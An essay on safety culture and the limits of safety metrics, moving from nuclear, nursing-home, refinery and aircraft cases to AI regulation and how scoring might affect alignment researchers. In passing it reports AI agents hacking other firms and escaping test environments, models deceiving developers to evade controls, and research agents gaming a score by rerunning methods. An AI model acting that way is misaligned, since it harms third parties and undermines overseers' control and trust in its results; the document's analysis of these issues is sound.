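A nuclear plant can neglect safety for years before anything goes wrong. Serious accidents are too rare to measure safety by, so regulators and companies track other things, such as whether staff followed procedures, completed the paperwork or avoided minor injuries. People can do well on all of these and still miss the conditions for a disaster. The nuclear industry coined the term "safety culture" for what these checks leave out.

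### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" first appeared in a 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident by an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It spread before it had an agreed meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues the attention they deserve, "as an overriding priority". Put simply, a safety culture is the shared habits and values that lead an organisation's members to put safety first even when no one is checking.

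The group warned that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. Before starting a task, a worker should ask what could go wrong, whether anything is unusual and what she would do if a fault appeared. The engineer who stays to listen to a noisy pump has this attitude, which no procedure could fully spell out.

The Chernobyl accident was only partly a failure of attitude. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a consultancy's article on the accident, cites an account in which several vital operating rules had never been written, so the operators did not break them when they put the reactor in an extremely dangerous state. No one had told the plant's staff how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power. Operators with a more questioning attitude might have stopped, but better rules and franker information would also have helped.

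The IAEA's experts didn't regard incentives as a threat to this attitude. They wanted managers to reward good safety attitudes, base bonuses on safety as well as production, and discipline people for gross negligence without leading staff to hide mistakes. They also wanted regulators to avoid overly prescriptive requirements, which is closer to Frey's view.

Other industries adopted the idea of safety culture. In a foreword to IAEA (2002), the agency's head wrote that formal systems are essential but that companies must also win their workers' commitment. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, notes that no definition is universal and lists several, from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic". Because the term is so loose, an investigator can blame almost any accident on a poor safety culture.

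Safety culture also differs from intrinsic motivation. It can decline because experienced people leave or managers stop responding to warnings, even if everyone who remains cares about safety as much as before.

### Nuclear plants that followed the rule to the letter

The best comparison of mechanical and thoughtful compliance comes from the American nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required each newly licensed plant to set up a group of five full-time engineers, independent of power production, to learn from safety incidents there and elsewhere. Marcus (1988), in *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations*, studied how 13 plants responded, using the plants' official documents and 80 interviews.

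He classified five plants as "rule-bound" and the other eight as "autonomous". The rule-bound plants copied the commission's standard text exactly or, if they were older plants exempt from the new requirement, did little beyond the existing rules. Some of the autonomous plants reworked the requirement to fit their own organisation, and some of the exempt ones voluntarily planned or created a similar group.

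| Average per plant | Rule-bound plants (5) | Autonomous plants (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported safety events, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| Reported safety events, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 |
| Events due to human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 |
| Serious events, 1982 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

The rule-bound plants had three times as many events due to human error. The difference in serious events was small enough to be chance.

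Two of the rule-bound plants and two of the autonomous ones had almost identical safety groups on paper, with five engineers on site who reported to someone at head office. At the two rule-bound plants, the engineers worked in a temporary building in the car park and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. A plant manager pointed to a huge stack of their recommendations and held his thumb and forefinger a quarter of an inch apart to show how many he had acted on. The two autonomous plants had set up their groups voluntarily, and staff there respected the engineers' experience and promptly carried out their recommendations.

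Poor safety may have led plants to follow the rule by rote, rather than the other way around. The rule-bound plants already had nearly twice as many safety events as the others in 1981, and that record alone correctly predicted how 11 of the 13 plants would respond. Marcus suggests that managers of plants with poor records feel they must follow rules exactly, while regulators give plants with good records more freedom. He describes a vicious circle in which poor safety leads to rote compliance, which then keeps safety poor.

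He tried to separate the two by adjusting for the number of events in 1981, and the rule-bound plants still had about 25 more human-error events. But he couldn't adjust for human-error events in 1981, because the commission had changed how it defined them. If operators at the rule-bound plants had always made more mistakes, the adjustment would have missed much of that difference.

The timing also raises doubts, because Marcus's team conducted the interviews between February and September 1982, the same year he counted the errors. Some of the autonomous plants had only planned their new groups or partly staffed them, so those groups can't have prevented many errors yet. More likely, well-run plants both made fewer errors and took more initiative. The plants may also have differed in what they reported, since a plant that follows every rule strictly may be more likely to report every error.

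Marcus thinks losing control to the regulator created resistance. That is close to Frey's account, but the study didn't measure anyone's motivation before or after the requirement. The manager with the stack of paper may have resented having the group imposed on him, or he may never have cared much for outside advice.

### Ritual compliance in nursing homes

Ritual compliance means following required safety procedures while losing sight of their purpose. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) took the idea from the sociologist Robert Merton and applied it to nursing-home regulation in the United States, England and Australia. Their research ran from the 1980s to the 2000s and included observing many inspections. It is better evidence of how ritual compliance arises than of how common it is.

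Inspectors made the staff of one very poor American home add goals to residents' care plans. The staff chose goals that were easy to reach, such as having a resident smoke in his room only three days a week. These goals met the inspectors' requirement but did nothing for the residents.

American nursing home inspectors had about a thousand federal and state standards to check, and one said they regularly used only a tenth of the state standards. Many standards came with a detailed checking procedure, so managers could prepare the right records in advance. One manager said this allowed "paper compliance without real compliance". Australia then had only 31 broad standards and no fixed procedures. Inspectors talked to residents and discussed the evidence for each standard as a team. Independent Australian raters agreed closely on how well a home complied, while agreement in the United States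 was much lower. Braithwaite and colleagues acknowledge that the studies behind this comparison were small and flawed, and agreement between raters doesn't show that their ratings were correct.

The detailed rules don't seem to have stopped the American inspectors from caring. Until 1990 they had to select residents at random for closer review, but some secretly added a resident who seemed neglected. (Others cheated to save time, for example by adding someone they had just chatted with over lunch.) In a New York study, an inspector was supposed to judge the treatment of a pressure sore from the patient's chart, but watched staff give the care instead and found it inadequate. The evaluators counted this as a departure from procedure.

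These inspectors broke the rules because they were still concerned about the residents. They lost time rather than motivation, which makes this a case of effort substitution. On one inspection, four nurses spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy when choosing the sample. The motives of the staff who wrote the pointless goals are harder to judge, since they may have been cynical, overworked or uninterested from the start.

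The researchers concluded that professional pride drove most of the improvement in Australian nursing homes and that praise from inspectors helped. The praise may have strengthened that pride, which would be crowding in, or the staff may have enjoyed the recognition. The researchers also thought that Australia closed too few bad homes and needed stronger enforcement, and the country's later record supports this. *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* (Sheehy, 2019) reports that inspectors found 45 of 72 homes run by Bupa, the country's largest provider, failing health and safety standards.

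### Bonuses for a low injury rate

A safety score can also improve because people hide incidents. Suppose each of 30 workers will get $100 if their crew has no recorded injuries this month, and one of them strains her back. If she reports it, she loses $100 and her colleagues lose a total of $2,900. She may well keep quiet out of loyalty. The injury rate looks better, but the company never learns about the awkward lift that hurt her. The bonus has an ordinary price effect on reporting injuries instead of preventing them, so this can happen without crowding out or effort substitution.

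Under-reporting is common in some workplaces. Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, studied 98 workers at three plants owned by one company. Fewer than 5 percent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but over 85 percent had work-related symptoms, and 30 percent had lost time or needed lighter duties. Some feared reprisals, and others thought pain was a normal part of the job. Managers were also aiming for zero reported injuries, but the study can't show how much this goal affected reporting because it included no comparable plants without one.

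There is little direct evidence on the effects of safety bonuses. In *Workplace Safety and Health*, the US Government Accountability Office (2012) found only six studies of the effects of safety incentive programmes. Two of them looked at injury reporting, and neither found a link. Several experts still told the office that rewarding low injury rates may discourage reporting. Such rewards clearly give people a reason to hide injuries, but it is unclear how often they do so.

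### Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then appointed a panel under former US Secretary of State James Baker to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips and falls, from process safety, which concerns preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP had mainly used injury rates to judge both.

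Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. At BP's Texas City refinery, they had fallen by 70 percent before the explosion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, and the company took this as a sign that conditions were improving. Through 2005, the only safety indicators in the refineries' business plans were two injury rates. The managers' performance contracts and bonus schemes had clear financial targets but none for process safety.

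This looks like effort substitution among managers, who had good reason to concentrate on what the company measured. They also made a separate mistake in misreading the measure. A manager who cared deeply about preventing explosions could still have neglected the risk if he believed a low injury rate showed the plant was safe.

EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, an article on the US Chemical Safety Board's findings, reports that BP's chief executive also ordered a 25 percent cut in the refineries' fixed spending after a merger in 1999. Texas City lost operators and training staff, and its equipment deteriorated. In 2004, BP executives asked the refineries to cut another 25 percent. EHS Today's *CSB*, a news report on the same investigation, says that the board's chair agreed when asked whether its conclusions came down to continued cost-cutting despite repeated warnings. BP disagreed, and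 its own investigation did not identify budget decisions as a critical cause. Baker's panel didn't find enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, but concluded that the company hadn't always provided adequate resources.

The best evidence of lost concern comes from an earlier BP task force, which the panel quotes. The task force found that cost pressures had discouraged staff from asking the right questions, and that "eventually staff stopped asking". The panel thought the same had happened at the American refineries. But people may stop asking because they no longer expect an answer, even if they are still worried. The task force also blamed pressure to save money rather than a safety score.

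The panel also surveyed staff at all five refineries in 2006:

| Favourable answers (%) | Cherry Point | Carson | Whiting | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 95 | 86 | 87 | 72 | 67 |
| Workers bother to report minor process incidents | 77 | 54 | 62 | 47 | 56 |
| Short-term financial goals don't compromise process safety | 83 | 80 | 69 | 56 | 54 |

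All five refineries had been judged on injury rates, so those targets can't on their own explain why Cherry Point's safety culture was so much stronger than Toledo's. The targets might have weakened safety culture everywhere, but there are no earlier survey figures for comparison. After interviewing more than 700 people, the panel described BP's workforce as conscientious and sincerely interested in preventing another disaster, but the explosion may have renewed their concern. On balance, cost-cutting and misdirected attention explain Texas City better than crowding out does.

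### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot pipe. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case, a documented argument that its risks were acceptable, for the Ministry of Defence.

Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), the barrister who led *The Nimrod Review*, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and the Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser failed to catch this. People in all three organisations assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk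 and prevented the accident.

This is a much clearer example of ritual compliance than Texas City, since the safety case existed to find this kind of danger. It is weak evidence of crowding out, though, because the people involved seem to have treated the exercise as a formality from the start. The document may also have done harm by reassuring people. An engineer who believes specialists have already examined every hazard has less reason to look for herself, however much she cares about safety.

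Haddon-Cave also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation, during which the ministry's priorities moved from airworthiness towards business and financial targets. Some officials may have come to care less about safety as a result, while others may have had too much to do or been replaced by people with a different background. An inquiry held after the accident can't easily distinguish between these explanations. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and have them written by the people who operate the equipment instead of outside contractors. This is similar to what Marcus saw at the plants that designed their own safety groups.

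### Random inspections in California

The strongest study in this area shows that outside enforcement can make workplaces safer. California's safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent more. There was no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

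Because the regulator chose at random, the result avoids the main problem in Marcus's study, where weaker plants may have been given less freedom. The result is hard to reconcile with any claim that outside control usually does more harm than good. The Chemical Safety Board also thought that too little government oversight contributed to the Texas City explosion.

But unlike a bonus for a low injury rate, the California inspections gave employers little reason to hide injuries, because inspectors looked for hazards and could fine an employer who failed to fix them. The researchers also counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which don't depend on the employer's safety records, although workers can still choose not to file a claim.

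The study doesn't show how inspections affected anyone's motivation. A saw guard installed after an inspection prevents injuries whether the employer acted out of concern or to avoid a fine. The guard also stays on the saw after the inspector leaves, so the inspector's departure doesn't test for lost motivation the way withdrawing a metric does. Some safety staff may have felt less trusted, while others may have been glad that someone finally backed them up. The single-site firms in the study also had mostly familiar hazards, which inspectors know how to look for. Compensation claims record injuries, but not whether employees became more or less willing to investigate something odd that had not yet hurt anyone.

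## What AI developers are judged on, and the alignment work that no score covers

The main laws on advanced AI judge developers on their documents, their procedures and the incidents they report. None fines a company for scoring badly on an alignment test, although a test result can still cost a developer a lot of money. Every instrument in the table applies to companies rather than the people who work for them.

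| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it judges | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | Risk assessments, procedures, incident reports, decisions to release | Fines, limits on a model's sale, recall |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework, whether the company follows it, incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
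| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Similar to California |
| Three federal bills | Not law | Models themselves, through evaluations | The government could block a model |
| AI Safety Index | Published rating | Policies, disclosures, some test results | A poor grade |
| SaferAI's ratings | Published rating | Risk management | A low score |

### The European code

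The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

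A company that signs must first write a framework that divides each of these risks into tiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, requires the tiers to be measurable and based on what a model can do. A company might, for instance, set one tier at the point where a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Before releasing a model, the company tests it, estimates the risk, allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or keep it off the market. If it is, the company explains why in a report, much like the safety case for the Nimrod, to the European AI Office, which enforces the rules.

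A test result can therefore delay a product, which may cost far more than a fine. This is the closest the chapter comes to a metric-based incentive for safety. But the tiers mainly concern what a model can do. A company may also take account of the model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, but it doesn't have to. It also sets the tiers and runs many of the tests itself, so it has a reason not to look too hard for problems. The chapter tries to counter this by requiring outside evaluators for most new models, as well as "open-ended testing" for unexpected behaviour. The AI Office can check that open-ended testing took place, but it will find it much harder to tell whether the testers were curious or only meeting the requirement.

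The chapter also commits companies to "a healthy risk culture", which is close to what the nuclear industry calls safety culture. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives examples. Staff can challenge decisions about risk, and they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. People use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports. The company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about a serious risk. None of these examples has a pass mark. If regulators started comparing companies by their survey results, they would create one, and staff who wanted to protect their employer might say they were comfortable raising concerns even if they weren't.

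One of the examples concerns incentives for the staff who assess risks. A company should discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment, but the code doesn't mention pay. A company could offer its risk assessors a bonus for accurate forecasts, which would add a metric incentive, or make sure their existing bonuses don't depend on a product launch, which would remove one.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as the preferred first step in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If those discussions aren't enough, the office can demand information, test a model itself, order safeguards, or have a model withdrawn. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law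 firm WSGR. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The first serious test of these powers arose from an incident rather than a score. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. On 5 December, the Chinese business outlet Yicai relayed a report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The companies had disclosed that their models escaped from test environments while being tested for hacking ability.

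### American laws and bills

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, such as breaking their own framework or failing to report a serious incident.

This lets a company decide much of what the state will hold it to. A promise to "take appropriate steps" is much harder to break than a promise to test for 20 specific dangers. Staff at the poor American nursing home did something similar when they set easy goals for residents. Publishing the frameworks helps a little, because critics can compare them.

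The incidents that companies must report include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Kodama and Chen note that deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. The exception is sensible because otherwise the researchers who looked hardest for deception would cause the most trouble for their employer.

New York's RAISE Act is much like the California law, but it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

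Members of the US Congress have also put forward three major bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. One would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. If approval depended on a government test of alignment, a company's income would depend on an alignment score much more directly than it does now.

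### Ratings and pay

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives each developer letter grades based on published policies, answers to a questionnaire and some test results. SaferAI, another nonprofit, scores companies on how they manage risk, largely from the frameworks they publish. Neither can fine a company, so a poor grade matters only if customers, investors, journalists or job applicants care about it. Both ratings also depend heavily on what a company writes down, so a team that spent a year on a strange result it never managed to explain would add nothing to its employer's grade.

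None of these laws or ratings sets anyone's pay, but managers could pass the pressure on by setting targets for their staff. Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with security plans, but those plans concern protection against hackers and have little to do with alignment. Companies seldom publish how they calculate bonuses, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer pays alignment researchers according to a safety score.

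### What a good score can achieve

Some alignment work is well suited to measurement. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes giving AI agents the job of correcting ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, giving in to harmful requests and inventing facts. The agents had up to 48 hours per failure to invent and test training methods, and each attempt took about 30 minutes of training.

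The agents worked towards a single score, based on three to five tests for each failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If a model started at 0.4 and reached 0.7, with 1 as the best possible result, the method had closed half the gap. The researchers then combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. Suppose a method closes 0.5 of the gap on one test and only 0.02 on another. The ordinary average is 0.26, but the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1. An agent gains little by working on the easy test and ignoring the hard one. This is a good defence against effort substitution between measured tasks, but it can't protect work that no test measures.

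The agents succeeded on all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Starting the agents off with a human idea didn't improve their results.

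The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to look good by luck. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. But agents will probably soon do much of the work of finding fixes for failures that already have good tests.

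People still did the work that made the score meaningful. They chose the ten failures, picked the tests, and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each test. They also noticed a problem the score had missed. A method failed automatically if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and all ten winning methods passed this check. But all ten lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The check was too coarse to catch drops much smaller than 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could have been chance, but ten out of ten probably wasn't. Someone had to look at all the results together to notice the pattern.

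### Failures that nobody has defined

An agent can't improve its score on a problem that no test measures. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no test because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to seem worth measuring. Those failures could become dangerous in a more capable model.

The number of new failures a team finds is also a poor basis for rewards, because the team could split one odd behaviour into six or report trivial ones. A year without a discovery might mean that the model is safe, or that the team looked in the wrong places or hardly looked at all. The researchers themselves are usually best placed to know which.

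Once someone has found and described a failure, other people can build a test for it. Scores therefore tend to cover failures that earlier researchers discovered when nobody was scoring their work. A later version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), suggests shortening this delay by training a model on the failures of earlier generations of AI to predict which failures the next generation will have. That could help with problems that grow gradually, but it would probably miss one with no earlier signs.

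Regulators can neglect this kind of search too. The experts who led the drafting of the European chapter praised the AI Office's staff but worried that urgent deadlines took up all their time. As a result, it was nobody's job to study developments at the frontier of AI and work out what they meant for the office. The experts recommended a separate unit for this. Like the plant engineer's protected hours, it would set aside time for the work, which makes sense because nothing suggests that the officials had stopped caring.

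### Judging which research matters

A company could ask experts to score research instead of counting results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) show how hard this is in *TASTE*. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to rate 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

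At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another researcher agreed 53 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

A simple calculation shows what this would mean for a bonus. Suppose that one of the two proposals really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

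agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts agree 53 percent of the time and their errors are independent, each picks the better proposal about 62 percent of the time. A bonus based on one expert's preference would therefore go to the worse proposal about 38 percent of the time. The true error rate could be higher, because researchers who share a blind spot will agree with each other and still be wrong.

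Discussion didn't help in general. Agreement afterwards was 49 percent overall, and rose to 68 percent only in the 65 of the 353 comparisons where the first researcher was strongly confident. To build a usable test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements in which the two proposals were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that experts agree 77 percent of the time on the 92 pairs that remained. The best AI model matched the experts' choice on 60 percent of these pairs, and most of the others did about as well as chance.

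The 77 percent figure is reasonable for the purpose, but it describes the easy cases. A manager who has to fund one of two promising projects can't skip the decision when the experts are unsure.

Some of the disagreement came from haste. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. With more time, and proposals closer to their own specialities, they would probably have agreed more often. But in 23 percent of cases they disagreed on factual questions, such as how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21 percent they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. More time might not settle those disagreements,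 since some concern AI systems that don't exist yet.

Ideas can also be judged by what other researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how closely AI models' proposals match the problems and methods that a research community later pursued. The paper stresses that this does not measure scientific merit, because a proposal that nobody took up may still have been valuable. It also found that experts who didn't know the source rated the AI's unmatched proposals as less feasible than unmatched papers by people, so the mismatch wasn't just a difference in taste. Rewarding safety researchers by this measure, though, would favour people who work on what everyone else is about to work on over those who study dangers the field is overlooking.

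Even people who want to give credit for less visible work find it difficult. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, tried to include early-stage research that is hard to describe. Its compilers say they mostly failed and instead captured work on problems clear enough to write a paper about.

### Unwelcome results and objections

A safety team can improve its score by leaving things out. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier result. A human team could do the same by repeating a safety test until the model passed and then reporting only the last attempt. The researchers guarded against one form of this by making each agent write down its method before it saw any results. Such rules help with planned tests, but they help less when a researcher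 finds something worrying that no plan covered and has to decide whether to tell anyone.

The number of problems reported is no better as a score, because a low count can mislead, just as a low injury rate can. A developer that reports nothing may have a safe model, or staff who are afraid to report problems. Disclosure can also harm the developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic may find if the Commission investigates the incidents they revealed. The European code tries to reduce this risk by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

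The law mostly protects people who report problems rather than rewarding them, so reporting still depends on people wanting to do it. In California, large developers must let staff who work on risk report serious dangers anonymously within the company, and must update them every month on what is being done. These employees can also go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them for it.

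Objecting to a release is probably the hardest kind of safety work to score. Suppose a researcher correctly estimates that a new model has a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm. If managers take her advice and hold the model back, nobody finds out what would have happened. If they release it, she will look wrong 95 percent of the time. Even if she objects to five such releases and managers ignore her every time, there is about a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) that none of them causes serious harm. Her record would then look the same as that of a colleague who objects to everything. Forecasters can earn a reputation for accuracy by making hundreds of predictions that are soon settled, but few people object to that many releases.

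A company can record objections and check that someone answered them, as the European code encourages. This makes objections harder to ignore, but it can't show whether they were good ones. Paying for objections would produce more of them and paying for smooth releases would produce fewer, but neither would make the objections more honest.

### Where people will still be needed

The two studies from August 2026 suggest that developers will need people most where their measures are weakest. Agents can already fix a failure when there is a good test for it. People still have to choose what to test and which research is worth doing, and they often disagree.

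The best model in *TASTE* matched the experts on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, so part of its weakness came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the experts. But a model that agreed perfectly with the experts would also share their mistakes, and if a model disagreed with them, it would be hard to tell which was wrong.

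If agents take over most of the scored work, alignment researchers could have more time for unscored work, and the two would compete less for their attention. But few researchers may be available, since Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies. A manager who knows her researchers' work mainly through their scores might also decide, after seeing the agents' results, that she needs fewer people.

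## Whether scoring AI developers would weaken their researchers' concern for safety

A regulator's score would affect an AI researcher only through her employer, and each manager above her could reduce the pressure it creates, pass it on or add to it. Suppose a regulator grades new models from 0 to 100 on a set of alignment tests and blocks any that score below 70. No current law works exactly like this, but a scheme requiring approval before release could. One company's model gets 64. The chief executive makes 70 a company goal, the head of safety gives each team a target, and a team leader brings up the tests in a researcher's annual review. Until then she had spent most of her time looking for failures that nobody has a test for. Whether she comes to care less about that work depends on how each manager handles the pressure to raise the score.

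### From the regulator to the company

The chief executive has an obvious reason to care about a score that can block a product, and this incentive probably outweighs any effect the score has on his own motives. Frey would also expect control from such a distant source to do little harm.

A regulator usually knows less about a model than the company that trained it, so Bénabou and Tirole's idea that an incentive can convey bad news hardly applies at this step. But the regulator may know more about the industry, since it receives incident reports from every developer. A company could take a strict new test as a sign that its rivals have been careless. In Sliwka's model, people who copy the majority respond to such news by becoming more selfish. A careful company could equally be relieved that its rivals now have to catch up.

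A company that had been aiming for 90 may also take a pass mark of 70 to mean that the government thinks 70 is safe enough, just as the parents in Haifa may have inferred from a small fine that lateness didn't matter much. Its leaders could then spend less on safety with a clear conscience. Their view of how much safety is enough would have changed, and a higher pass mark might change it back.

### From the company to the team

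Effort substitution is most likely where managers divide staff and budgets. Suppose a safety team has ten members, five of whom look for unknown failures. To pass the tests, the company hires four more people and moves three of those five onto test work. The team has grown by 40 percent, but only two people still look for unknown failures. The three who moved may be frustrated, but they would probably go back if they could.

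The extra hiring could also raise morale, as better equipment and supplies seem to have done for health workers in several national pilot programs. If a score leads a company to give its safety team the computing power the team has requested for years, the team may be delighted.

A company can also tie its researchers' pay to the score. Suppose it takes a $1 million fine out of a bonus pool that 200 people share equally, so each loses $5,000. If one researcher's extra month of work on the tests cuts the chance of the fine by one percentage point, she gains an expected $50. That gives her little reason to work harder, but she still gets the reminders, forms and progress meetings. A shared bonus removes most of the price effect and leaves whatever feels controlling about the scheme. On Frey's theory, she would do less if she resents the meetings, and about the same if she doesn't mind them.

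### From the team leader to the researcher

Most of the theories predict that crowding out will be worst between a researcher and her team leader. Frey expects it when the two people know each other, the work is interesting, and the worker is used to choosing it herself, all of which apply here. The workers who reacted worst in Herz and Zihlmann's experiment did challenging work and cared about more than money, as many alignment researchers do, although the experiment used short online jobs.

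New recruits have the most to infer from a target, because they don't yet know how often open-ended searches lead anywhere. If a recruit gets a bonus for raising test scores and nothing for searching, he could reason like Bénabou and Tirole's trainee and decide that the test work must be tedious, which would make the unpaid search look better. Or he could decide that the company has considered both kinds of work and found only one worth paying for, which would put him off the search. The second conclusion seems more likely, because employers usually pay for what they want. A team leader who has seen years of these searches has her own opinion of them, so she would learn more from the bonus about her boss than about the work.

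Promotions can change a safety team's priorities even if each researcher's motivation stays the same. A committee will find it easier to promote a researcher who raised the score by four points than one who spent the year on a strange result she couldn't explain. After a few rounds of promotions, people who like tests run the safety teams and hire others like themselves.

Scores may also reduce the credit a safety researcher gets for work that no test covers. Her colleagues know that this work doesn't count towards the company's grade, but researchers elsewhere may know only that she works on safety for a company that needs a better grade, and may suspect that she is there to help raise it.

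A researcher who looks for unknown failures is usually worried about what AI could do, but she is also curious. Her curiosity is closer than her worry to what Deci's students felt about their puzzles, so the laboratory evidence gives more reason to fear that scoring would weaken her curiosity. Similarly, in Jacobsen's survey of Danish teachers, control was linked more closely to lost enjoyment than to lost compassion. A researcher could stay just as worried and still find odd results less interesting. That would harm the search for unknown failures, and it would be hard to detect because she could still honestly say in a survey that she cares about safety.

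### Baum on making researchers want safe AI

The worry that outside pressure on AI researchers could backfire is not new. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) distinguished extrinsic measures, which constrain or reward researchers whether or not they want to build beneficial AI, from intrinsic measures, which encourage them to want to build it. He thought earlier research had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic measures were at least as important.

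Baum mainly argues that researchers' reactions can decide whether an outside rule works. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. By contrast, some people believe that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more burnings, because each one would become a protest against the ban. Neither example is quite crowding out. The dog owners may have come to think it wrong to leave a mess, which would be crowding in, or they may only fear their neighbours' disapproval. The flag burners would gain a new motive without necessarily losing an old one. A closer parallel in AI would be a researcher who resents a badly designed test so much that she does exactly what it requires and no more.

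Baum recommended four ways of making researchers want beneficial AI: cultivating social norms in their communities, choosing messengers they respect, framing the message to appeal to them, and attaching a stigma to AI that isn't beneficial. Little research existed on AI researchers, so he borrowed evidence from other fields such as environmental protection. He thought the AI field paid little attention to the social effects of its work, and his advice was about winning over researchers who didn't yet care. A regulator who scores developers today also has to avoid discouraging those who already care.

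Stigma is the least clearly intrinsic of his intrinsic measures. A researcher who avoids careless work because colleagues would shun her is responding to an outside penalty, and she may find it as controlling as a fine. Colleagues can also stigmatize the wrong people, such as someone who keeps objecting to releases.

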